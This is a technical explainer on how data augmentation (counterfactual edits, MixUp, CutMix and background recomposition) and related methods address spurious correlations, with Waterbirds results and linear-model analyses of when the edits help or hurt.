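# Data augmentation against spurious correlations: counterfactual examples, MixUp and CutPaste

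## What spurious correlations are and how augmentation is meant to break them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Models learn such links easily because training favours whatever predicts the answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites two examples. Networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. In ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of a tench (a freshwater fish) show an angler holding it, so a model can do well on that class by recognising anglers.

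The angler is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. The shape of the fish is a core feature, which determines the label even when the data change. Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, normally to give a model more variety. Against spurious correlations, the goal is narrower: to add or alter examples until the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

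Larger models still have this problem. Models that answer questions about images still report things that are not in the picture, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to links between objects and their usual backgrounds.

### The Waterbirds example

Much of the work on images uses one small dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each onto a new scene: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The model has to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set 95% of each kind sit on the matching background. That makes four groups, a group being all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature.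 Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give their sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, which are rare in training and go against the usual link between bird and background. A rule that classifies images by background alone is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) and wrong on the other 240, which are the minority-group images.

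Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction for image xᵢ moves away from its label yᵢ. No term in that average refers to groups. The background rule already does very well by this measure, and a large network can memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues observed roughly that. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified every training image correctly, then scored 97.3% on average on new images and 60.0% on the group where it did worst. The second figure is its worst-group accuracy. The average looks so good because it weights each group by its share of the training set. In the test set itself each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so without the weighting the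 background rule would get 50%.

Worst-group accuracy under standard training varies widely with experimental details. Sagawa and colleagues measured 6.7% when they stopped after one pass through the data, while Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9% for the same type of network. A gain can therefore be judged only against a baseline from the same experiment.

Models that never trained on Waterbirds also do poorly on it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, two models that match pictures to captions. Roder and Schweighofer got 70.6% from Qwen3-VL, a model that follows written instructions, after telling it to ignore the background.

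Standard training does teach a network the core features of birds, but the network's final decision gives too much weight to the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a normally trained network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any minority images, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, but the paper reports similar results on other datasets without pre-training.

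### When a feature counts as spurious

In Waterbirds, we know the background is spurious because the dataset was built that way. In other datasets, correlation alone cannot show which features are spurious. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that the usual statistical tools have no concept of a spurious association, so they define it in causal terms. On their reading, a feature is spurious if changing it would not change whether the label applies. The background in a photo of a gull is spurious in this sense, because a gull in a forest is still a gull.

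Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement on the model. Z is the factor that should not matter, and X(z) is the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z and all else stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. On Waterbirds, such a model gives the same answer for the same bird whether the background is a lake or a forest. They also explain that the unwanted link between Z and the label can come from a common cause or from how the data was collected. For example, if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then "horror" will predict a high score.

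Someone still has to decide which features are spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even if changing the feature wouldn't change the label, and that a feature can be uncorrelated with the label even if changing it would. The paper concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes domain knowledge.

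In language, some spuriously correlated words also affect the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts two examples. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is favourable. The second example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There, "not" is correlated with "contradiction" partly because the crowd workers who wrote the examples tended to use negation, but deleting it often changes the correct label. The paper separates the cases with two probabilities: necessity, the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced, and sufficiency, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. The director's name is low on both, while "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency.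 Invariance is the wrong goal for words like "not", since a good model has to use them together with their context.

### Editing, blending and recomposing

A counterfactual example is a training example changed as little as possible so that only one chosen factor differs. People use the term for two quite different things.

A label-flipping edit changes a core feature and therefore the label. Kaushik and colleagues, whose crowd workers wrote the first collection of such edits, give the example of a review that mentioned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and awarded 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the rating to 8 stars, and left everything else as it was. With both versions in the training set, "sports movie" occurs once with each label and so predicts neither. The edit is meant to break the link between the label and whatever the editor left unchanged.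 The editor must know which words make the review negative, but need not know which spurious features the rest of it contains.

An attribute edit changes a spurious feature and keeps the label. Kaushik and colleagues cite an example from earlier work on gender bias, which changes "he" to "she" in a sentence about a doctor in a hurry and leaves the rest alone. The edit is meant to break the link between the label and one specific feature, so someone has to name that feature in advance and find every word that carries it. Deciding which words those are can be hard. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, gives the example of turning American English into British, where "colors" must become "colours" but it is less clear whether "congress" should become "parliament". The survey also warns that edits can introduce new spurious correlations, for instance when writers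 who are no longer allowed to use negation all fall back on some other habit. The two kinds of edit are easy to tell apart on Waterbirds, where swapping the bird is a label-flipping edit and swapping the background is an attribute edit.

People can make such edits by hand, which produces fluent text but takes a lot of work. Swapping words from a list takes less work but misses cases. Language models can rewrite whole passages.

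MixUp does without any notion of what the features are. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*, class it among the methods that combine several examples, as opposed to those that transform one example and keep its label. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, draw two training examples at random and average them, inputs and labels alike:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂,  y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

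The labels are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. At α = 1 every weight is equally likely; as α approaches 0, nearly all weights fall close to 0 or 1, and MixUp turns into standard training. Zhang and colleagues wanted a network's output to change in a straight line between training examples, so that the network memorises less and reacts less to tiny input changes designed to fool it. They were not trying to address backgrounds, and random blending might leave the link between label and background intact. When 70% of a landbird on land is blended with 30% of a waterbird on water, the label is 0.7 landbird and the background is 0.7 land, so the two agree as well as they did before. The same is true of any blend of two majority images, which make up about nine in ten random pairs on Waterbirds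 (0.95 squared).

Selective mixing chooses which examples to blend. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), describes a method called LISA that does this in two ways. It can blend images with the same label and different backgrounds, so that the background varies while the label stays fixed, or images with the same background and different labels, so that the background doesn't help predict the label. Both are meant to break the link between background and label. LISA requires group labels for the images, as well as some images from minority groups. Zhang and colleagues had tried the first variant for general accuracy but set it aside because blending only within a label gave none of MixUp's gains.

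CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with the same rectangle of another. In the notation of Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*,

x = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B,  y = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B,

where M is a mask with 1 for each pixel that image A keeps and 0 inside the rectangle, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The rectangle measures √(1 − λ) of the image's width and the same fraction of its height, so it covers 1 − λ of the area. A dog picture with a cat patch over 40% of it gets the label 0.6 dog, 0.4 cat. Yun and colleagues wanted networks to use the whole animal, legs as well as head, so the link they meant to weaken is the one between the label and any single telling region. The method needs no knowledge of groups or objects, which has a cost. If the patch from a waterbird picture happens to contain only sea, the label still moves 40% towards "waterbird", and the network gets a lesson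 in exactly the wrong thing. Restricting CutMix to pairs with the same label avoids this.

Recomposition, loosely known as CutPaste, cuts along the outline of the object. For an image x of a bird, let m be a mask with 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, so that x ⊙ m is the bird and x ⊙ (1 − m) is the scene with a hole in it. Roder and Schweighofer use one network to predict the mask and another to fill the hole. Training then pastes randomly chosen birds onto randomly chosen scenes and keeps the bird's label. Since the choice of scene does not depend on the bird, the background stops predicting the label. This is an attribute edit for images, and it requires knowing where the object is. Roder and Schweighofer trained the mask network on 287 images in which they had marked the bird patch by patch. They did not need background labels, because they drew scenes evenly from landbird and waterbird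 pictures, which is nearly the same as drawing evenly from land and water backgrounds when label and background almost coincide.

### Methods that leave the examples alone

Reweighting makes rare groups count for more in training, either by repeating their examples or by giving them a larger weight in the loss. If each example's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group, one image of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 images of landbirds on land.

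GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. It needs strong regularisation (limits on how closely the network may fit the training data) or early stopping to do well, because once a network fits every training image, no group has a high loss left to reduce.

Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces the final layer of a network after standard training. The new layer, which turns features into a decision, is trained on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. Kirichenko and colleagues used DFR to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%.

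These are strong baselines that take little compute, and any augmentation method ought to beat them or do something they cannot. The obvious opportunity is when minority examples are missing. Repeating 56 images 62 times adds no new image, and an empty group has nothing to repeat. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the minority images from training, the worst-group accuracy of last-layer retraining fell from 90.7% to 15.1%. Editing and recomposition can create the missing examples, but selective mixing needs some to start with.

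### Three yardsticks that can disagree

Worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the test data and measures the effect of the spurious feature that defines the groups. Out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on the same task with data from another source, such as film reviews from a different website. Many things differ between the two sources, including spurious features that nobody has thought of. A challenge set contains test examples designed so that a model relying on one particular spurious feature gets them wrong. HANS, a well-known challenge set for language inference, uses pairs of sentences that share their words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but a model that relies on word overlap will predict that it does.

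Success on one kind of test does not carry over to the others. A model can pass a challenge set by reversing the shortcut. On a test made only of minority images from Waterbirds, a model that labels every bird on land a waterbird and every bird on water a landbird scores 100%. Challenge sets also test things besides the shortcut. Joshi and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on two sets of high-overlap pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second. It got 56.2% right on HANS and 93.6% on pairs from the ordinary development data. Many HANS items depend on grammar that is rare in the training data, so grammar, rather than reliance on overlap, probably explains part of the gap.

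Even when methods are judged by the same measure, results differ between datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the method with the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark. They attribute this to the two benchmarks measuring different things. They measured how much better a reweighted model accounts for the worst group than a standard model does. On a logarithmic scale, the difference was 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where the spurious correlation is evidently not the main difficulty. Zaazou and Thomas tested a deliberately simplified version of their own method, which reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on synthetic images and 11.7% on real photographs from elsewhere.

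Reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature may also help little when something else changes. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of ImageNet models on images with shuffled backgrounds. The models became better at recognising objects on unfamiliar backgrounds but improved only slightly on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, where the background is not the main difference.

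Veitch and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the invariant model with the lowest expected loss in the training domain is also the best invariant model in the new domain. This holds if the label shapes the input (as a reviewer's opinion shapes the review), only the spurious link changes, and the labels keep their proportions. If the input shapes the label instead, as when the text of a review earns it "helpful" votes, the guarantee needs further assumptions. When the data source changes in practice, we seldom know whether these assumptions hold.

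The evidence on augmentation comes from several kinds of study, which test different things. Mathematical analysis can establish exactly when an operation removes a spurious correlation, but only in models simple enough to solve. Controlled experiments on text can separate the effect of counterfactual edits from the effect of having more data, one task at a time. Reward models score a language model's answers during its training, so experiments on them test the edits where a shortcut can spread to the language model's behaviour. Benchmarks with known groups measure failures from spurious correlations directly, but only for features that someone has labelled. Recomposed images give the tightest control over the background, but the results may not hold for unedited photographs. Audits of side effects check for damage that doesn't show up in the headline accuracy.

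## Mathematical analysis of counterfactual edits

Label-flipping edits are supposed to break the link between the label and every feature the editor leaves unchanged. In a simple enough model, we can calculate exactly whether they do. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses such a model to explain why training on edited data sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

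*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) illustrates the problem with two reviews, "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). A simple word-counting classifier gives "book" and "good" a weight of +1 and "movie" and "boring" a weight of −1. An editor then adds "The book is not good" as a negative review and "The movie is fascinating" as a positive one. "Book" and "movie" now occur once with each label, so their weights fall to zero, as intended. Unfortunately, the weight of "good" also falls to zero, because the editor made the review negative by inserting "not" and left "good" in place.

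### Complete edits in a linear model

In Joshi and He's model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example consists of core features x_r and spurious features x_s, which are lists of numbers with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise around a centre that depends on the label:

x_r ~ N(yμ_r, σ_r²I),  x_s ~ N(yμ_s, σ_s²I).

In positive examples, x_r therefore scatters around μ_r and x_s around μ_s, and in negative examples they scatter around −μ_r and −μ_s. At test time the link between y and x_s may change while the link between y and x_r stays the same, but we cannot tell from the training data which link is the stable one.

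The classifier is a weighted sum wᵀx, fitted by least squares to unlimited data, so its weights solve Cov(x,x)w = Cov(x,y). Write μ for [μ_r, μ_s] and set all variances to 1. Then Cov(x,y) = μ and Cov(x,x) = I + μμᵀ, which gives

ŵ = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²).

If μ_r and μ_s each have length 1, this is [μ_r/3, μ_s/3], so the spurious features get as much weight as the core features. Least squares on the core features alone would give w_inv = [μ_r/2, 0].

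Counterfactual augmentation adds an edited copy of every example, with the opposite label and with core features shifted by −2yμ_r, from the centre of the old class to the centre of the new one. The edit leaves the spurious features unchanged. Half of the positive examples are now originals with spurious features around μ_s, and half are edited negatives with spurious features around −μ_s, so the spurious features of the positive class average to zero. The spurious features no longer covary with the label or with the core features, and least squares returns exactly w_inv.

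### Edits that miss part of the core

The same cancellation applies to any core feature that the editor leaves unchanged. Suppose the edits shift only one part of the core, x_r1, but not the rest, x_r2. In the edited copies, the label flips while x_r2 stays around its old centre, so x_r2 loses its covariance with the label and gets zero weight. Let a = ‖μ_r1‖² be the share of the core signal that the edits reach. The solution is then [μ_r1/(1 + a), 0, 0].

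Joshi and He measure a model's error as the mean squared difference between its output and that of w_inv, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. Their Proposition 1 states that incomplete edits do worse than no augmentation if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. The effect is real, but the threshold should be 0.5. Direct calculation gives an error of 1/6 without augmentation and

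(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with incomplete edits, and the two are equal at a = 0.5.

The discrepancy comes from one term in the proof. The error of the incompletely edited model expands to 1/2 + a/(1 + a) − c, where c comes from the covariance between the two models' outputs. Joshi and He's appendix sets the covariance between the edited and unedited core features to zero, which makes c = a. But in the test data both sets of features depend on the label, so they covary, even though they are independent among examples with the same label. Including this covariance makes c = 2a/(1 + a).

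At a = 0.25, the corrected error is 0.30, compared with 0.167 without augmentation, so the edits increase the error. At a = 0.9, the corrected error is 0.026, so the edits greatly reduce it. The published formula leads to the same conclusion at both values, and to a different one only when a is between 0.5 and 0.767.

Accuracy also crosses over at a = 0.5 when the spurious features are noise. The same assumptions give these accuracies for three kinds of test data:

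| Training data | Spurious link as in training | Link absent | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Edits reach the whole core | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Edits reach a = 0.9 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Edits reach a = 0.25 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Each model trained on edited data scores the same in every column because it does not use the spurious features. Even with perfect edits, it scores eight points below standard training when the spurious correlation still holds in the test set, but it scores higher when the correlation reverses, even if the edits are poor. Two experiments on edited data may therefore disagree only because their test sets differ.

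### Attribute edits and misplaced edits

Incomplete attribute edits, which change a spurious feature and keep the label, behave differently from incomplete label-flipping edits. In the same model, suppose we add a copy of each example in which the features carrying a share b of the spurious signal move to the other class's centre. The error is then (1 − b)/(2(3 − b)), which falls steadily from 1/6 at b = 0 to zero at b = 1. This is because an attribute edit breaks only the links between the label and the features it changes, whereas a label-flipping edit breaks the links between the label and all the features it leaves unchanged.

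*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for linear Gaussian regression with hidden common causes. The augmentation adds random noise to the input only in directions that do not affect the outcome. With unlimited data, it never takes the fitted model further from the true causal relationship than standard training does, but it brings the model closer only if the noise disturbs spurious features. Rotating photographs of birds, for example, would probably do little to reduce a model's reliance on their backgrounds. The guarantee doesn't cover edits that change the outcome, such as adding or removing the word "not".

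Counterfactual edits can also change the wrong sentence. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) consider a program that should flip a beer review's verdict on smell but rewrites the sentence about taste instead at a rate α. They assume that the replacement text concerns smell with probability 1 − α, whichever sentence it replaces. Their formulas then simplify to show that, after one round of augmentation, the core text keeps a fraction 1 − α of its advantage over guessing and the spurious text keeps a fraction α.

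Suppose smell predicts the label 90% of the time and taste 85%, as in one of Plyler and Chi's examples. After one round with α = 0.27, smell predicts it about 79% of the time and taste about 59%. A program retrained on this data should make fewer mistakes, so they repeat the process. They prove that, given enough data and a low enough initial error rate, the repetition removes the spurious signal. If the initial error rate is above a threshold, it removes the core signal instead. For these figures and unlimited data, the threshold is a lenient 53% or so, but the result assumes that the core text was the better predictor to begin with.

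### A test with random words

For real text, nobody can list the core features and check whether the edits covered them. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) derives an indirect test from another linear model. In this model, a hidden common cause influences a core feature and a spurious one, and only the core feature causes the label. Least squares correctly gives the spurious feature zero weight, because that feature adds no information about the label once the core feature is known.

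This changes if the classifier sees the core feature only through measurement noise. With all the model's coefficients and other variances set to 1, and noise of variance s, the weights are

core: 3/(3 + 2s),  spurious: s/(3 + 2s).

At s = 1 the weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and at s = 3 they are equal. The spurious feature now helps because it gives a second hint about what the noise obscures. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text has an effect similar to that of noise. If the label causes the features instead, as in Joshi and He's model, the spurious feature gets some weight even without noise.

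The model suggests that noise in the core words of the training text should make a classifier rely more on spurious words and hurt its accuracy most on data from other sources. Noise in the other words should do less damage there, or even help. Kaushik and colleagues took 1,700 IMDb film reviews for which they had edited versions, and put random words in place of either the words that the editors had changed or the words they had left alone. They then trained classifiers on these reviews and tested them on reviews from IMDb and Yelp. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all the words of one kind were random. The SVM (support vector machine) is an older kind of classifier that uses word frequencies here, and BERT is a pre-trained language model.

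| Classifier | Words replaced | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The damage on Yelp follows the predicted pattern. This is striking because most words in a review are unedited, so replacing them destroys more text than replacing the edited ones. However, only the SVM improved outright.

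The evidence is weaker for language inference. BERT's accuracy on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres, fell from 75.6% to 53.3% when noise was added to the words that people had highlighted as decisive. It fell to 70.8% when noise was added to the other words. But the experiment used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these pairs had more highlighted than unhighlighted words, so some of the gap may reflect how much text was corrupted.

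Human judgement seemed to matter, because the pattern did not appear when an attention-based classifier, rather than people, chose the "important" words. Kaushik and colleagues also compared the human edits with reviews whose sentiment four automatic style-transfer programs had flipped. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 83.3% after training on human edits, 80.0% after training on the same number of unedited reviews, and between 61.8% and 78.4% after training on the automatic versions. Those programs date from 2017 to 2020, so the comparison is weak evidence about current language models.

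The paper describes its analysis as speculative and notes that a spurious association may still hold in a new domain. For example, an association between genre and sentiment in book reviews could well hold for audiobooks, in which case ignoring it would not improve accuracy.

### Whether the label causes the text

Kaushik and colleagues reach much the same conclusions about editing whichever way the causation runs. The direction matters more when one constrains the model directly instead of editing the data. Veitch and colleagues define a model as counterfactually invariant if its output stays the same when only the irrelevant factor Z changes. They show that this implies two different conditions on unedited data, one for each causal direction.

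In film reviews, the reviewer's opinion Y causes the text, and the genre Z should not matter. If 30% of horror reviews and 70% of romance reviews are positive, a model that classifies every review correctly will predict positive at those same rates. Its predictions f(X) then depend on genre overall, but not among reviews with the same true label. The right condition is therefore independence within each label, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Forcing equal rates of positive predictions across genres would make the model misclassify some reviews.

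In other problems the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a product review is helpful. Let Z be the review's sentiment, and suppose it is linked to the votes by a common cause, such as book buyers both writing cheerful reviews and voting generously. An invariant model f uses only the content that sentiment does not affect. In Veitch and colleagues' causal graph that content is independent of sentiment, so the model's predictions should be too, f(X) ⊥ Z. Requiring independence within each label would be wrong, because among reviews voted helpful, the cheerful ones owe more of their votes to generous readers, so the gloomy ones should have better content on average. If the link comes from how the data were selected instead of a common cause, the within-label condition applies again, provided the association is purely spurious.

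Veitch and colleagues turned each condition into a penalty on differences between the model's predictions for different values of Z. These penalties need labels for Z but no counterfactual examples. In a test on clothing reviews, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry information about the score. Switching the altered words changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews with the within-label penalty, which fits this case, and in 2.8% at best with the overall penalty. Strong overall penalties also badly reduced ordinary accuracy. On unaltered product reviews where the label shapes the text, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was without a penalty.

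Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because they concern distributions of predictions, not individual texts. Paired edits can enforce invariance for each text, if someone can produce them.

The within-label condition has a practical benefit that *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) spells out for data from several sources, with Z as the source. If f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, then

P(f(X) = ŷ) = Σ_y P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) P(Y = y).

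The model's error rate no longer depends on the mix of labels within each source. If one hospital starts sending mostly positive cases, the error rate stays the same as long as the overall proportion of positives does not change and the model classifies cases of each label as before.

### Generating examples under confounding

A confounder is a common cause of the core and spurious features. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, measure its effect by the mutual information between the features, which is how much information one gives about the other. They prove that in their causal graph, setting either the core feature or the spurious features, or both, independently of the confounder reduces this mutual information to zero. Since setting the core feature alone is enough, a generator need not control every spurious feature separately.

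The proof applies to the generated examples, and adding them to the originals weakens the link between background and label without removing it. Suppose there are two labels and the background matches the label in 95% of the originals. In copies with a randomly drawn core feature, the background matches the label half the time, so it still matches in 72.5% of an equal mixture of originals and copies. If the copies always flip the core feature instead, the background matches in 5% of the copies and exactly 50% of the mixture. Joshi and He's edits always flip the core feature, so they cancel the link completely.

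MixUp and CutMix work on finished images instead. Reddy and colleagues point out that a patch cut from a confounded image still contains the confounded combination of shape and colour. In one of their tests, the digit, its colour and the background colour formed a fixed combination in 95% of the training images, and the test images had no such link:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.1% |
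| Repeating the images without the link | 57.4% |
| CutMix | 32.0% |
| New digits from a generative adversarial network | 41.0% |
| New digits from a diffusion model | 73.8% |

The adversarial network and the diffusion model were both meant to change only the core feature, so the 33-point gap between them comes from how well each did this. Both also learned from the training images in which the spurious correlation does not hold. The method therefore needs some of these minority examples, and the theory does not remove that need.

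### From a linear model to a large network

Joshi and He's calculation for a linear model shows that incomplete edits can make a classifier worse even with unlimited data and perfect fitting, so neither more edits of the same kind nor better optimisation would fix the problem. The calculation does not cover how a network learns its features.

Rescaling a feature does not change the predictions of least squares. If every value of a spurious feature becomes 64 times larger, its weight becomes 64 times smaller. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that scale does matter for neural networks. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, they varied how well a feature predicts the label separately from how easily a network can extract it. The core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the spurious feature 85%, but when they amplified the spurious feature 64-fold, networks relied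 on it more than the best possible classifier would. This bias grew with network depth. They proved, with some approximations, that wide two-layer networks have the bias if they use ReLU, a standard nonlinear unit, but not if they are linear. Size had a similar effect in images. ResNet-18, an image network, relied more on a large shape than on a smaller one that predicted the label better.

This matters most when edits weaken a spurious link without removing it. A background that fills most of a photograph may still influence a network more than its remaining correlation justifies. But *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that shortcuts are more available to a network when they correlate more strongly with the label, so weakening the correlation may also reduce this extra influence.

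Linear models also assume that the core features are the same whether or not the spurious feature is present. This assumption often fails in language. In an experiment described by He, RoBERTa-large was trained to do inference on sentence pairs with high word overlap, balanced so that overlap did not predict the label. It still did worse on pairs with low overlap. According to He, these pairs require different core features, which the model had rarely or never seen in training. Breaking a correlation does not add the missing features to the training data.

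The threshold at a = 0.5 also does not apply to real text, where nobody knows what share of the core signal a set of edits covers. Joshi and He used the model only to motivate experiments, in which training on one type of edit sometimes lowered accuracy on other types.

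## Mathematical analysis of MixUp

A counterfactual edit changes one chosen factor, while MixUp takes a weighted average of two whole examples and their labels, so its effect on a spurious correlation is harder to predict. MixUp has no effect on the least-squares classifier in Joshi and He's model. When the two examples in a pair are independent, mixing multiplies the covariances among the features and between the features and the label by λ² + (1 − λ)². This multiplier cancels from both sides of Cov(x,x)w = Cov(x,y), so the weights w stay the same.

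Most classifiers minimise the logistic loss (cross-entropy) instead, and MixUp does change the result for this loss. Such a classifier outputs the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of the positive label. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example with a single input x. A quarter of the labels are positive at x = −1 and three quarters at x = 1, and standard training matches both frequencies with a slope of ln 3. Between these points, the average label of MixUp's blended examples rises in a straight line, while the predicted probability follows an S-shaped curve. The best slope under MixUp is therefore smaller than ln 3.

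### What random pairs reward

Suppose we blend a positive image (label 1) with weight λ and a negative image (label 0) with weight 1 − λ. MixUp labels the blend λ, so the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's logit is ln(λ/(1 − λ)), whichever two images we used. At λ = 0.75 this target is ln 3, or about 1.1. In standard training every label is 0 or 1, so there is no such target, and the loss on a correctly classified image keeps falling as the logit grows in magnitude.

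A model can easily fit the mixed target using a feature that has the same value in every image of a class, because that feature also has the same value in every blend with the same labels and λ. An unchanging background is such a feature, but an object usually isn't, because its size, pose and colour vary.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove that this can lead MixUp to ignore the object. Their classifier is linear, with output wᵀx, and the labels y are +1 or −1. They split the features into a low-variance part x_L, which stands for the background, and a high-variance part x_H, which stands for the object. The data are bounded and average to zero. The theorem on MixUp also assumes that:

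- the background differs between the classes on average, E[y x_L] ≠ 0;
- the object varies within the classes, so that the covariance matrix of y x_H exceeds ρI for some ρ > 0;
- λ has a symmetric distribution that does not reduce MixUp to standard training.

Every w* that minimises the MixUp loss then satisfies

‖w*_H‖ < O(‖Σ_L‖),

where Σ_L is the covariance matrix of y x_L. As the background becomes constant within each class, the weight on the object goes to zero, however well the object separates the classes. (The published proof supports this bound only with the square root of ‖Σ_L‖, but that also goes to zero.)

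The contrasting theorem concerns standard training with weight decay, a penalty of (β/2)‖w‖² on large weights. It assumes that the object separates the classes better than the background. Precisely, for every direction u of length 1 in the background features, there is a direction v of length 1 in the object features with y vᵀx > y uᵀx for practically every example. The minimiser then satisfies

‖w*_H‖² ≥ ½‖w*‖².

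At least half of the squared weight is on the object, although the background may keep some influence. The same holds without weight decay for the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches when a linear classifier can separate the training data. The same dataset can satisfy the assumptions of both theorems.

### Why any spread in the output costs

Let the background be 0.1 in positive images and −0.1 in negative ones. The object is 1 or 3 in positive images and −1 or −3 in negative ones, with equal probability. Now blend a positive image with a negative one at λ = 0.75. The background of the blend is always 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05, but the object can have four different values:

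| Objects in the pair | Object in the blend | Output from the object (weight 1.1) | Output from the background (weight 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −3 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 3 and −3 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.1 |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

A background weight of 22 produces the target of 1.1 every time, which gives an average loss of 0.562, the lowest possible for a label that is 75% positive. An object weight of 1.1 produces the target only on average, and its loss is 0.632. Even the best weight on the object alone, about 0.69, gives a loss of 0.612.

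The general proof rests on the same comparison. For a given λ and a given pair of labels, the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the output R. If its curvature is at least γ, then

E[loss(R)] ≥ loss(E[R]) + (γ/2) Var(R).

Mixed labels give extreme outputs a very high loss, which keeps the weights bounded and therefore the curvature above zero. Because the data average to zero, the two class centres lie on one line through the origin. A large enough weight on the background can therefore produce any average output that a weight on the object can. It does so with almost no variance, whereas any weight on the object adds some.

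A background weight of 22 is ideal only for λ = 0.75. The ideal weight is about 20 at λ = 0.6 and about 27 at λ = 0.9, and it is even larger for pairs with the same label because their label is certain. If λ is uniform between 0 and 1, the best compromise is a background weight of about 35. The best object weight is still exactly zero, because the object's average value in every kind of blend is 20 times the background's, so the object adds only noise. This classifier labels every training image correctly but would mislabel every image if the backgrounds were swapped. Standard training with weight decay gives the object 10 to 30 times as much weight as the background, so it would classify all the swapped images correctly.

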